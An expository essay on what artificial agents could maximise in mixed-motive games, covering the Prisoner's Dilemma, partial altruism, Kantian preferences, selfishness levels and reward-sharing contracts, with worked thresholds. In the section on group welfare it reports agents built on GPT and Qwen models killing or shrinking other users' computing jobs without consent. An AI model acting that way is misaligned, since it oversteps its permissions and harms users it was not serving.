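# Partial altruism and Kantian preferences as objectives for artificial agents

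## What can an agent be built to maximise when interests partly conflict?

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, each fleet fishing a lake gains from its own catch, but all of them lose if the stock collapses. Software agents that act for different people also play such games, and their builders must decide what they should maximise. An agent could maximise its own return, the welfare of everyone in the interaction, or something in between. Economists and evolutionary theorists have studied two intermediate objectives closely. Partial altruism counts the other players' gains but gives them less weight than the agent's own. Kantian preferences, named after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, give weight to what the agent would gain if everyone acted as it does.

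In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of four to sixteen researchers a separate AI agent and had the agents share one overnight budget of computing tokens, which was too small for all the jobs. Each agent started with its own user's requests and could message the others. Teams built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed work worth 30% of the best achievable total, while a single agent that served every user reached 64%. Some of the shortfall came from disorganisation, since many agents in the largest teams never acted. But the users also wanted different things from the same budget, and the users' opening messages included no rule for weighing one user's work against another's.

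### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the standard example of such a conflict in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can bind the other to a promise. A common version has these payoffs, with A's points first and B's second:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
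|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose each player wants only its own points and the two meet once. If B cooperates, A gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both defect and each gets 1 point.

Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. If one player switched to cooperation, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Roemer (2018), in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, notes that mutual defection is stronger than a Nash equilibrium. In most games a player must guess what the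 others will do before it can find its best reply, but here defection is the best reply whatever the opponent does.

An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Mutual defection is inefficient because both players would prefer the 3 they each get from mutual cooperation to the 1 they each get from defecting. The other three outcomes are all efficient, including the two in which one player gets 5 and the other gets nothing, because any change would leave the player with 5 worse off. Pareto efficiency therefore rules out waste but still allows one player to exploit the other.

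Social welfare, the sum of all players' payoffs, distinguishes the outcomes more finely. It is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one exploits the other and 2 when both defect. A player who cooperates with a cooperator loses 2 points and gives the other player 3, while one who cooperates with a defector loses 1 and gives the other player 4. Cooperation always gives the other player more than the cooperator loses, which is why purely selfish players achieve much less total welfare than they could.

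### Material payoff and objective

The points in the table are material payoffs, which are what a player gains, such as money, reward or, in evolutionary biology, offspring. An agent's objective is the quantity it acts to maximise, which economists call its utility or its preferences. Game theory often treats the two as the same by assuming that the numbers in the table already include everything a player cares about. For an artificial agent they can differ, because the designer chooses the objective, while the material payoff depends on the rules of the game and on what the other side does. For example, an agent that maximises the sum of both players' points still collects only its own points.

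Distinguishing an agent's objective from its payoff lets us ask whether an agent that aims at something other than its own payoff can end up with a higher payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a pair of such agents can. Two players who both care enough about something else to cooperate get 3 points each, while two players who care only about their own points get 1 each.

An agent's dispositions also matter to the person it acts for. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 language models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with exactly the payoffs above. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Because every model faced the same payoffs, the payoffs cannot explain this spread, which Affonso attributes mainly to how each developer trains its models. A user who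 switches models may unknowingly change how cooperative their agent is in negotiations.

### Maximising the agent's own return

The simplest objective is the agent's own payoff, or that of the person it serves. The designer doesn't need to know what others want, and the user knows whose interests the agent serves. Others also can't exploit the agent's goodwill, because it gives their payoffs no weight. When nobody else's choices affect the result, this objective has few drawbacks.

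The difficulty is the 1 in the bottom right corner of the table. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models, instructed to maximise their own points, in four one-shot social dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with the milder payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. Five of the six almost always defected. The average score was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The models understood the games well enough, and they scored low because they followed the instruction.

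One remedy is to leave the agents selfish and change the rules around them. Tewolde and colleagues tried several such changes and prefer this route because, they argue, a kinder objective works only if users or developers choose to install it. When the models could propose and accept contracts that attached payments to particular actions, the average score rose to 0.80. Repeated play with the same partner brought it to 0.59, and showing players a new partner's record brought it to about 0.3 at best. These gains are large, but contracts need someone to enforce them and a payoff that one party can transfer to another, and repetition needs partners who meet again. Without such conditions, a designer who wants a better result than mutual defection has to consider changing the agents' objective.

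### Maximising the welfare of the group

An agent at the other end of the range maximises social welfare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agent A now compares a total of 6 points from cooperating with 5 from defecting if B cooperates, and 5 with 2 if B defects, so it cooperates in both cases. Two agents with this objective get 3 points each, for the highest possible total of 6.

A group-serving agent can be exploited when the other agent has a different objective. It cooperates even when it knows the other will defect, so it gets 0 and the defector gets 5. By its own standard this is a success, because a total of 5 is better than the total of 2 if both defected, and a more intelligent agent with the same objective would make the same choice. Tests by Tewolde and colleagues show how badly a cooperator can do against defectors. The sixth model, OpenAI's older GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time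 in three of the four games. It scored −0.13, less than it would have scored if everybody had defected. When a simulated population shifted towards whichever models scored higher, its score fell to −0.34 and defectors displaced it. GPT-4o had no group objective, and in some cases it recognised that defection was the better move but randomised anyway to remain unpredictable. But a defector gains from cooperation whatever the motive behind it, so any agent that cooperates without considering whom it faces could suffer similar losses.

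An agent that acts for someone also faces a problem of loyalty. A tenant who sends an agent to negotiate a lease does not expect it to value the landlord's income as much as the tenant's savings. If A serves a user and cooperates with a defector, the user gets nothing. The agent may have done good overall, but the user did not ask for that and may reasonably look for another agent.

An agent that maximises the total takes no account of who gets what, because splits of 5 and 0, 0 and 5, and 2.5 each are all worth 5. In the shared token budget scenario, Paliskara and colleagues found that agents built on GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while those built on Claude Opus 5 never did. Agents usually finished more valuable work in runs with such interference than in runs of the same scenario without it. Judged by the total,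 the interference looks like an improvement, though not to a user whose job was killed, and the comparison cannot prove that it caused the higher scores. Opus 5 also spread results more evenly across users than Claude Sonnet 5 or the GPT models did, which a score based on total value does not measure. A designer can replace the sum with a measure that penalises inequality, but must then defend a particular view of fairness as well as a concern for the group.

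### Counting others for a fraction

The idea of a middle course is older than game theory. Victorian moral philosophers, above all Henry Sidgwick, contrasted egoism, the pursuit of one's own happiness, with utilitarianism, which counts everyone's happiness equally. Edgeworth (1881) objected in *Mathematical Psychics* that any number of cases lay between the two, in which another person's happiness "counts for a fraction".

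Edgeworth puts this into algebra in a footnote in the same book. Two parties, X and Y, are bargaining; X's own utility is P and Y's is Π. A sympathetic X maximises P + λΠ, where λ is a "coefficient of effective sympathy", and Y does likewise with its own coefficient. If both parties are purely self-interested, they could settle anywhere along a "contract-curve", a line of deals from which no small change benefits both (economists now call these deals Pareto-efficient). Edgeworth saw that as sympathy grows, the curve shortens until it shrinks to the deal with the greatest total utility, so even partial concern for the other side leaves the parties less to disagree about.

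Edgeworth expected the weight a person gives another's welfare to shrink with the social distance between them, and he thought the typical person of the nineteenth century was an "impure egoist". The economic part of his book nevertheless starts from the principle that every agent acts only from self-interest, as most economists did for a long time. In the modern version of partial altruism, the agent maximises its own payoff plus a weight α, between 0 and 1, times the others' payoffs. By setting α, a designer can place the agent anywhere between pursuing only its own payoff (α = 0) and pursuing social welfare (α = 1).

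### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

An agent with Kantian preferences is still concerned with its own payoff, but it evaluates an action partly by what would follow if the others took the same action. The economist Jean-Jacques Laffont brought this reasoning into economics in *Macroeconomic Constraints, Economic Efficiency and Ethics* (Laffont, 1975), which its subtitle calls an introduction to "Kantian Economics". His leading example was why people, at least in some countries, do not leave their beer cans on the beach. As Long (2016) explains in *The Impacts of Other-Regarding Preferences and Ethical Choice on Environmental Outcomes*, one can makes almost no difference to the person who drops it, and the walk to a distant bin is tiresome. Perhaps people hope to set an example, but this is unlikely to work among strangers. Laffont supposed instead that they ask what they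 would get if all the others did the same.

Suppose a hundred people visit the beach with one can each. Every abandoned can reduces each visitor's enjoyment by 1 cent's worth, and walking to the bin takes effort worth 20 cents. A selfish visitor leaves the can, saving 20 cents and losing 1. A Kantian visitor also counts only their own losses, but imagines everyone doing the same. They would lose 100 cents if everyone left their cans, so they make the 20-cent walk. A full altruist also walks to the bin, because leaving the can would cause the other ninety-nine visitors a combined loss of 99 cents.

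By the same reasoning, a Kantian agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma compares the payoff if both cooperate (3) with the payoff if both defect (1). Roemer states the rule as "take the action I'd like everyone to take" and stresses that a player who follows it is thinking of its own welfare. Roemer treats the rule as a way of choosing, which leads to a separate theory of equilibrium, rather than as an addition to an agent's preferences. Long notes that the player doesn't need to believe the others will act likewise. A fully Kantian agent can therefore be exploited in the same way as a group-serving one, since it cooperates with a known defector and gets 0.

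In *Homo moralis*, Alger and Weibull describe an agent that can be partly Kantian. It puts weight 1−κ on its actual payoff and weight κ, its degree of morality, on the payoff it would get if the others acted as it does. The agent is purely self-interested at κ = 0 and fully Kantian at κ = 1. A fully Kantian agent may not maximise the group's welfare. If one phone call is enough to summon an ambulance and somebody has already made it, an agent that maximises the group's welfare will not make another. A fully Kantian agent ignores the earlier call, because it considers only what would happen if everyone called or everyone stayed silent.

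The litter example also leaves out a difficulty that Laffont acknowledged. Its visitors are identical, so the meaning of "the same action" is obvious. When people differ, it can only mean the same kind of action, and what counts as the same kind depends on the model. If one visitor sits next to the bin and another has a bad back, somebody has to decide whether doing the same means walking the same distance, making the same effort or leaving the same amount of litter.

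"Kantian" here refers to a formal rule about universalized actions, not to Kant's moral theory. The rule is inspired by the categorical imperative, which in one of its formulations tells people to act only on principles that they could will to become universal law. The Montreal Review's *Kantian ethics and economics* points out that there is much more to Kant's moral philosophy than the imperative and the duties it implies. The economists' rule also differs from the imperative itself, because it ranks universal practices by how much the agent would gain from them, whereas the imperative is supposed to bind people whatever they want. Kant's strictest duties also allow no compromise with self-interest, and any κ between 0 and 1 is such a compromise.

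## How do partial altruism and Kantian preferences change what an agent does?

Putting weight on other players' payoffs, or on universalized payoffs, changes what an agent does only if the weight is large enough to outweigh what the agent gives up. The weight needed depends on the game and on what the opponent does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent that values its opponent's points half as much as its own will defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector, which its designer probably did not intend.

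### The two formulas

Write π(x, y) for the material payoff of a player who uses strategy x against an opponent who uses strategy y. In a symmetric game the opponent then gets π(y, x). A partial altruist maximises

u(x, y) = π(x, y) + α·π(y, x)

and *homo moralis* maximises

w(x, y) = (1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x).

Alger and Weibull (2017) compare the two objectives in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* and call an agent with Kantian preferences a moralist. The moralist's formula doesn't include the opponent's payoff. At κ = 1 it doesn't include the opponent's actual strategy y either, so a fully Kantian agent acts the same way whatever it expects the opponent to do. A full altruist (α = 1) still has to know what the opponent will do, because that affects how much good the altruist's action does.

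Fosgerau and Weibull (2026), in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, stress that κ describes a preference, not a belief. The arithmetic would be the same if κ were the probability that the opponent will copy the agent, and a footnote in *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) compares the effect to "magical thinking", the false belief that one's own action influences the other player's. The difference matters for an agent that learns. An agent that cooperated because it expected imitation would stop once it saw that others did not imitate it, while a moralist has no mistaken belief to correct.

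### Thresholds in the Prisoner's Dilemma

If the opponent cooperates, an altruist values cooperating at 3 + 3α, its own 3 points plus α times the opponent's 3. It values defecting at 5, because the opponent then gets nothing. Cooperating is at least as good once α reaches 2/3. If the opponent defects, the altruist values cooperating at 5α and defecting at 1 + α, so cooperating is at least as good once α reaches 1/4.

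Against a cooperator, a moralist values cooperation at 3, because its actual payoff and its payoff if both acted alike are both 3. It values defection at (1 − κ)·5 + κ·1 = 5 − 4κ, so it cooperates when κ is above 1/2. Against a defector, it values cooperation at 3κ and defection at 1, so it cooperates when κ is above 1/3.

The same steps work for any Prisoner's Dilemma. Game theorists write T for the temptation payoff (5 here), R for the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S for the "sucker's payoff" (0).

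| | Cooperates with a cooperator if | Cooperates with a defector if |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | α ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3 | α ≥ (P − S)/(T − P) = 1/4 |
| **Moralist** | κ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/2 | κ ≥ (P − S)/(R − S) = 1/3 |

An altruist with α = 0.5 lies between its two thresholds, so it defects against a cooperator and cooperates with a defector. Facing a cooperator, it values cooperation at 4.5 and defection at 5, so it defects and leaves the other player with nothing. Facing a defector, it values cooperation at 2.5 and defection at 1.5, so it cooperates and gets nothing itself. This happens because α is the most the agent will give up to give someone else a point. Cooperating with a cooperator means giving up 2 points to give the other player 3, or 0.67 per point given, which is more than α. Cooperating with a defector means giving up 1 point to give 4, or 0.25 per point given, which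 is less than α. The agent's objective doesn't take into account whether the other player deserves the points.

Two such altruists also do not settle on mutual cooperation, because their valuations turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into the game of Chicken, in which each player wants to do the opposite of the other. In each of the two pure-strategy equilibria, one agent cooperates and gets 0 while the other defects and gets 5. The total of 5 is much better than the total of 2 that selfish players achieve, but one user gets all of it. In a third equilibrium, each agent cooperates with probability 2/3 and averages about 2.6 points. A moralist behaves in the same perverse way over a narrower range, with κ between 1/3 and 1/2.

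Other payoffs reverse the pattern, as in Alger and Weibull's example with T = 10, R = 8, P = 4 and S = 0. An altruist in this game cooperates with cooperators when α is at least 1/4, but with defectors only when α is at least 2/3, so at α = 0.5 it appears to reciprocate. Its objective is the same as before and doesn't include reciprocity, but the agent now gives up less by cooperating with a cooperator (T − R = 2) than with a defector (P − S = 4). For the same reason, the moralist's threshold is lower with cooperators (1/3) than with defectors (1/2). A designer who sees an agent cooperate selectively in one game therefore can't assume that it will do so in another.

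### What the altruist and the moralist look at

Alger and Weibull explain that, when deciding whether to defect on a cooperator, the altruist considers the harm to its opponent, which depends on S, while the moralist considers what would happen if both defected, which depends on P. Suppose the exploited player in the running example loses 3 points instead of getting 0. The altruist's threshold against a cooperator falls from 2/3 to 1/3, because defection now does more harm, but the moralist's stays at 1/2. If the exploited player gets 0 as before, but the payoff for mutual defection rises from 1 to 2, the altruist's threshold stays at 2/3, while the moralist's rises from 1/2 to 2/3 because mutual defection is now less bad.

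The payoff from mutual defection thus affects the moralist's choice even when the opponent is certain to cooperate and mutual defection is impossible. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) treats this as the qualitative difference between Kantian morality and preferences such as altruism, inequity aversion or reciprocity. An altruistic agent also needs to know how its action affects others, while a moralist needs to know what would happen to itself if everyone acted the same way. The effect on itself may be easier to estimate when other people's payoffs are private.

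The moralist's thresholds in the table apply when it must pick a single action. If it can randomise, it also universalizes the randomisation. Take a moralist with κ = 1/2 who faces a certain cooperator, so that both actions are worth 3 to it. If it tosses a coin instead, its actual payoff averages 4. If both players tossed coins, each would average 2.25. The coin toss is therefore worth 3.125, more than either action. Alger and Weibull show that a moralist's utility is quadratic in its own probability of cooperating, and when R + P is less than T + S, as here, a mixture can give it more utility than either action alone. In the running example, a moralist that may randomise always cooperates with a cooperator only if κ is at least 2/3, and with a defector only if κ is at least 1/2. An altruist never strictly gains by randomising against a given opponent. The designer of a moralist therefore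 has to decide whether "the same strategy" means the same action or the same probability of each action.

### Where the two objectives agree

The four thresholds are equal in the donation game, a simpler kind of dilemma. Each player can give up c to give the other a benefit b, where b is greater than c, so T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Substituting these values into the table gives c/b for every threshold. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c whatever the other player does, so the altruist has no reason to treat cooperators and defectors differently. The moralist gives up c and would receive b in the universalized case, so it cooperates when κb is at least c.

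Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change these results. The milder Prisoner's Dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues gave to language models, with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, is a donation game with c = 1 and b = 2 and 1 point added to every payoff, so all four thresholds are 1/2. An experimenter who watches an agent play only games of this kind can't tell altruism from Kantian morality. The two do differ in the running dilemma, where, with a weight of 0.6 and a cooperating opponent, an altruist defects and a moralist restricted to the two actions cooperates.

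The two objectives often agree when players choose an amount rather than one of two actions. Alger and Weibull consider a public good to which each player contributes an amount x, and each player's payoff is the square root of total contributions minus x². An altruist and a moralist with equal weights contribute the same in equilibrium. With two players, each contributes 0.31 if both are selfish, 0.41 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.50 at a weight of 1. Contributions rise gradually with the weight, with no threshold. The match between altruist and moralist follows from a more general result. At a symmetric equilibrium where nobody is at the limit of what they can choose, a small change in one's own contribution affects both objectives in the same way if their weights are equal (α = κ). The result does not cover large changes, so the two sets of equilibria can still differ in other games.

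### More than two players

The altruist's formula extends simply. With n players, agent i maximises its own payoff plus α times the sum of everyone else's:

uᵢ = πᵢ + α·(sum of πⱼ over all j ≠ i).

For the moralist there is a choice to make, because "everyone acts as I do" is no longer the only alternative to "nobody does". Alger and Weibull imagine that each of the other players, independently and with probability κ, switches to the moralist's strategy, and the moralist maximises its expected payoff in that imagined lottery. With two opponents who play y and z, the objective is

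w = (1 − κ)²·π(x, y, z) + κ(1 − κ)·[π(x, x, z) + π(x, y, x)] + κ²·π(x, x, x).

The first term covers the case where neither opponent switches, the middle terms cover the cases where one does, and the last term covers the case where both do. In a large population, a fraction of about κ of the others would switch.

On the beach with a hundred visitors, each abandoned can costs every visitor 1 cent, and walking to the bin costs 20 cents. Under the formula, a moralist who leaves its can loses 1 cent from that can and, in the imagined lottery, an average of 99κ cents from visitors who also leave theirs. It walks to the bin if 1 + 99κ is at least 20, so κ must be at least about 0.19. An altruist counts its own 1 cent loss plus α times the 99 cents that others lose, so it walks if α is at least about 0.19. The two weights coincide, as in the donation game, because the effect of each person's action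 adds to the effects of everyone else's.

Partial altruism and Kantian preferences can lead to different choices when the effect of one agent's action depends on what the other does, as with the redundant ambulance call. Suppose the ambulance's arrival is worth 10 to each of two bystanders, calling reduces the caller's payoff by 1, and one of them has already called. A moralist compares 9 for calling again with 10(1 − κ) for staying silent, so it makes the second call once κ reaches 0.1. An altruist never makes the second call.

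Fosgerau and Weibull apply the n-player formula to shopping. In a large population, a consumer buys a polluting good only if its value to her exceeds its price by more than κ times the environmental cost she expects. With κ = 0.3 and expected damage of €10, the value must exceed the price by more than €3. If the price already includes a €10 tax and she knows that the government returns the revenue to everyone, she buys whenever a selfish consumer would. Her degree of morality is the same, but she cares about what would happen if others used her rule, and if everyone bought the good, the returned revenue would equal the damage.

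### How much altruism a game requires

Instead of fixing a weight and asking what the agent does, one can fix the desired outcome and ask how large the weight must be. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a multiple a of social welfare to every player's payoff. The selfishness level of the game is the smallest a at which some outcome with the highest social welfare becomes a Nash equilibrium. (They consider only equilibria without randomisation.)

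In the running dilemma, mutual cooperation is then worth 3 + 6a to each player, and defecting on a cooperator is worth 5 + 5a. The two are equal at a = 2, so the selfishness level is 2. Apt and Schäfer also calculate the level from a deviation's "appeal factor", which is the deviator's gain divided by the loss of social welfare. Defecting gains the defector 2 points and lowers the total by 1, which again gives 2. For a whole game, they find the highest appeal factor at each suitable optimum, and the lowest of these is the selfishness level. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, or adding a constant, leaves the level unchanged.

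Adding players can raise or lower the selfishness level, depending on the game. In Apt and Schäfer's n-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator gives up c to give b to each of the others, and the level is c/(b(n − 1) − c). With c = 1 and b = 2, it falls from 1 for two players to 0.06 for ten, because one player's sacrifice helps nine others instead of one. In their public goods game, a central authority multiplies all contributions by m and divides the result equally. If m is no larger than n, the level is (1 − m/n)/(m − 1). With m = 2, it rises from 0.5 for four players to 0.98 for a hundred, because the total return on a contribution stays the same but the contributor gets a smaller share of it.

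The level is finite for every finite game with an "ordinal potential", a single function that rises exactly when a player who changes strategy gains. These games include congestion games, such as drivers choosing among roads. More generally, a finite game has a finite level exactly when it has a stable social optimum, one from which no player would profit by moving to another outcome with the same total payoff. A unique social optimum is always stable. Matching Pennies, where one player wins whatever the other loses, has an infinite level because every outcome has the same total payoff, so altruism can't create an equilibrium. Its level drops to 0 if the definition allows randomised strategies.

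Apt and Schäfer's version of the Tragedy of the Commons also has an infinite level, for a different reason. Each player takes a fraction x of a common resource and gets x times the fraction left unused. Welfare is highest when the players together take exactly half. Suppose two fleets take a quarter each and one increases its take to 0.26. It gains 0.0024 while total welfare falls by 0.0001, which gives an appeal factor of 24. An increase to 0.251 has an appeal factor of 249. Near the best outcome, the loss to the group shrinks much faster than the gain to the individual, so for any finite a, a player still prefers some small amount of overuse.

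Partial altruism can recover most of the welfare lost to overuse in this game, although Apt and Schäfer correctly conclude that no amount of involvement in social welfare will lead the players to choose an optimum. If each of two fleets gives weight α to the other's payoff, each takes 1/(3 + α) of the resource in the equilibrium where both earn something. Selfish fleets achieve 89% of the maximum welfare, and fleets with α = 0.5 achieve 98%. With ten fleets, the figures are 33% and 92%. The infinite selfishness level means that only full altruists eliminate overuse entirely, but a designer may not mind a little overuse.

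The definition requires only that a best outcome be an equilibrium, so bad equilibria may remain. In the game with payoffs 10, 8, 4 and 0, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at α = 1/4, but mutual defection remains one until α = 2/3. The definition also counts only the players' welfare. Apt and Schäfer find an infinite level for Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce, but their "social optimum" is the output that maximises the firms' joint profit. Altruism among the firms would make them act more like a cartel, at their customers' expense.

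### The same number in different papers

An agent's behaviour depends on the weight it puts on each other player's payoff relative to the weight on its own, because multiplying the whole objective by a positive number changes no choice. Conventions express this weight differently, so an agent that just barely cooperates with a cooperator in the running dilemma has an altruism of 2/3 by one convention and 2 by another. Apt and Schäfer prove that four versions from the literature, with weights a, β, γ and δ below, are equivalent after conversion.

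| What the agent maximises | Equivalent α | Value at the running dilemma's threshold | α if the weight is 0.5, two players | α if the weight is 0.5, ten players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| own + α × sum of others | α | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| own + a × social welfare | a/(1 + a) | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| (1 − γ) × own + γ × social welfare | γ | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1 − β) × own + β × group average | β/(n − (n − 1)β) | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
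| (1 − δ) × own + δ × sum of others | δ/(1 − δ) | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| s × own + (1 − s) × average of others | (1 − s)/((n − 1)s) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.11 |

A weight of 0.5 can therefore describe a full altruist or an agent that gives other people almost no weight. Conventions that use an average are the most misleading, because the concern for each individual shrinks as the group grows while the stated weight stays the same. An engineer who tunes an agent in pairs at β = 0.5 and then deploys it in groups of ten cuts its α from 1/3 to 1/11. In the last row, s is the weight the agent keeps for itself, so a higher number means less altruism.

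No single table can convert α into κ, because the matching values depend on the situation. In the running dilemma, an altruist with α = 2/3 matches a moralist with κ = 1/2, while in a donation game the matching weights are equal. In the ambulance case, no value of α produces the moralist's second call.

### Altruism on a logarithmic scale

All the altruistic objectives in the table value an extra point the same whether its recipient has many points or few. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, object that this can demand extreme sacrifices from one person to raise the total. Their agent maximises the logarithm of its own reward plus α times the sum of the logarithms of the others' rewards. On a logarithmic scale, doubling a small reward counts as much as doubling a large one, so the objective heavily penalises leaving a partner with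 almost nothing. At α = 1, the agent maximises the product of all rewards instead of the sum.

For two players, the condition for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium is

α ≥ log(T/R)/log(R/S) when T is greater than R.

If T is no greater than R, a player gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator, and the threshold is 0. The threshold is at most 1 only if T × S is no greater than R², that is, if the product of the two players' payoffs is no higher when one exploits the other than when both cooperate. Xu and colleagues note that standard payoff matrices meet this condition.

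Logarithms require strictly positive payoffs, and one payoff in the running dilemma is 0. Adding 1 point to every payoff gives T = 6, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 1. The threshold against a cooperator is then 0.29, less than half the ordinary altruist's 2/3. Against a defector, the threshold is log(P/S)/log(T/P), or 0.63. With α = 0.5, the logarithmic altruist therefore cooperates with cooperators and defects on defectors, the reverse of what the ordinary altruist does. It defects on defectors because cooperating would halve its own reward, from 2 points to 1.

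However, this pattern depends on the constant. With 10 points added instead of 1, the thresholds become 0.55 and 0.31, and the perverse ordering returns. With 0.1 added, the first falls to 0.14 and the second rises above 1, so even an agent with α = 1 would never cooperate with a defector. Unlike an ordinary altruist's choices, a logarithmic altruist's choices depend on where zero is, so the designer has to decide what counts as having nothing. But the designer no longer has to compare units between people, because multiplying one player's rewards by 100, say by counting cents instead of dollars, only adds a fixed amount to the logarithm and changes no choice.

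### Getting the same incentives by payment

Selfish agents can have an altruist's incentives if they own a share of one another's rewards. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study contracts in which each agent keeps a proportion s of its rewards and divides the rest equally among the others. Each agent then maximises its own income after transfers, as given in the last row of the table. The researchers look for the largest s that makes cooperation the best choice whatever the others do, so that agents give away as little as possible.

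If each agent in the running dilemma keeps a share s of its reward and transfers the rest to the other, an agent that defects on a cooperator ends up with 5s, while mutual cooperation gives it 3 because the transfers cancel out. Against a defector, it gets 5(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when s is at most 0.6 in the first case and at most 0.8 in the second, so the agents can keep just under 60% of their rewards and still prefer to cooperate. At exactly 60%, they are indifferent against a cooperator, as an altruist is at α = 2/3. Willis and colleagues object that the selfishness level, as a remedy, does not explain where the extra reward comes from. Apt and Schäfer do account for it, by scaling the payoffs so that the total stays the same. In the running dilemma, this gives each player 60% of its own points and 40% of the other's, which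 is the same contract as s = 0.6.

A contract has an advantage over altruism for the person an agent serves. If an altruist with α = 2/3 cooperates and its opponent defects, the altruist's user gets nothing. Under the 60% contract, the defector must give the cooperator 2 of its 5 points.

When each agent affects only a few others, sharing reward equally among all of them can make agents give away more than cooperation requires. Willis and colleagues describe three agents in a ring, where defecting earns an agent 1 and cooperating gives 3 to the next agent. If everyone shares equally, each agent can keep at most 60% of its own reward before defecting becomes the better choice. If each gives a share only to the agent whose cooperation benefits it, the limit rises to 75%. In a ring of ten, the limits are 25% and 75%. Targeting has no advantage when every agent affects every other equally. A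 designer of altruistic agents could likewise give weight only to the parties that an agent's actions affect.

A contract can also attach payments to particular actions instead of sharing all income. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) proposes an equilibrium in which players pay one another not to deviate, and describes the payment as "a commitment device rather than a charitable act". The payer will offer at most what it would lose if the other player deviated, and the recipient will accept any payment that covers what it would gain by deviating. In the running dilemma, a cooperator would lose 3 points if its partner defected and the partner would gain 2, so any payment between 2 and 3 can sustain cooperation. The ratio of the partner's gain to the cooperator's loss is 2/3, which is also the altruist's threshold. The contracts that Tewolde and colleagues offered to language models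 worked similarly and took effect only if everyone signed.

Like other contracts, reward sharing needs transferable payoffs and enforcement. Willis and colleagues suggest that courts or self-executing code could enforce it. Agents must also have a reason to sign. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they do, because each expects 1 point without a contract and gets 3 with one. In Willis and colleagues' version of Chicken, a selfish player who expects the opponent to cooperate anyway would refuse, because defecting would earn 4 points and the contract only 3.

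## What is a Kantian equilibrium, and how does it differ from having Kantian preferences?

Altruism, Kantian preferences and contracts all change what an agent values or receives, and the agent then looks for its best reply to the other players. Roemer, an economist at Yale University, proposes keeping preferences selfish and changing how agents choose. A player at a Nash equilibrium takes the others' actions as fixed. At a Kantian equilibrium, each player considers only changes that everyone makes together, and wouldn't gain from any of them. In both cases, players consider only their own payoffs.

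Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, contrasts Kantian equilibrium with the usual approach in behavioural economics, which explains cooperation by adding a sense of fairness or a "warm glow" to people's preferences. A parent may feel a warm glow after helping a child with a task, but helps so that the child will succeed. Similarly, Roemer thinks people who recycle may feel good about it, but do it because it is what they would like everyone to do. For the designer of an artificial agent, the usual approach means changing the agent's objective, while Kantian equilibrium means changing the procedure by which it picks an action.

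### Simple, multiplicative and additive equilibrium

In a simple Kantian equilibrium, all players take the same action, x\*, and each of them prefers this to any other action they could all take. If Vᵢ is player i's payoff, then for every player i and every action x,

Vᵢ(x\*, …, x\*) ≥ Vᵢ(x, …, x).

Identical players all want the same x\*, but players who differ usually don't. For example, the owner of a fast boat and the owner of a slow one would like everyone to fish for different lengths of time. Roemer's other two definitions therefore let players take different actions. Under these definitions, each player considers what would happen if everyone changed their action in the same way, rather than if everyone took the same action.

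In a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, which Roemer set out in *Kantian Equilibrium* (2010), no player would like everyone to multiply their actions by the same factor. A fisher who wants to fish 10% longer has to consider whether she would like everyone to fish 10% longer. For every player i and every factor r ≥ 0,

Vᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ≥ Vᵢ(rx₁, …, rxₙ).

In an additive Kantian equilibrium, no player would like everyone to add the same amount to their actions, or subtract it. A hunter who wants a two-hour nap has to consider whether she would like every hunter to take one. For every player i and every feasible r, positive or negative,

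Vᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ≥ Vᵢ(x₁ + r, …, xₙ + r).

### One fishery, several outcomes

Suppose two fleets share a lake, and a fleet that catches x earns x(12 − total catch). Each unit of catch is worth less as the total grows, so each fleet's fishing lowers the other's earnings.

If the other fleet catches y, a selfish fleet does best with x = (12 − y)/2. Both fleets are playing best replies when each catches 4, and each then earns 4 × (12 − 8) = 16. If both instead catch the same amount x, each earns x(12 − 2x). This is highest at x = 3, the simple Kantian equilibrium, where each earns 18. Neither fleet is playing a best reply there, because if one stays at 3, the other could catch 4.5 and earn 20.25, leaving its partner with 13.5.

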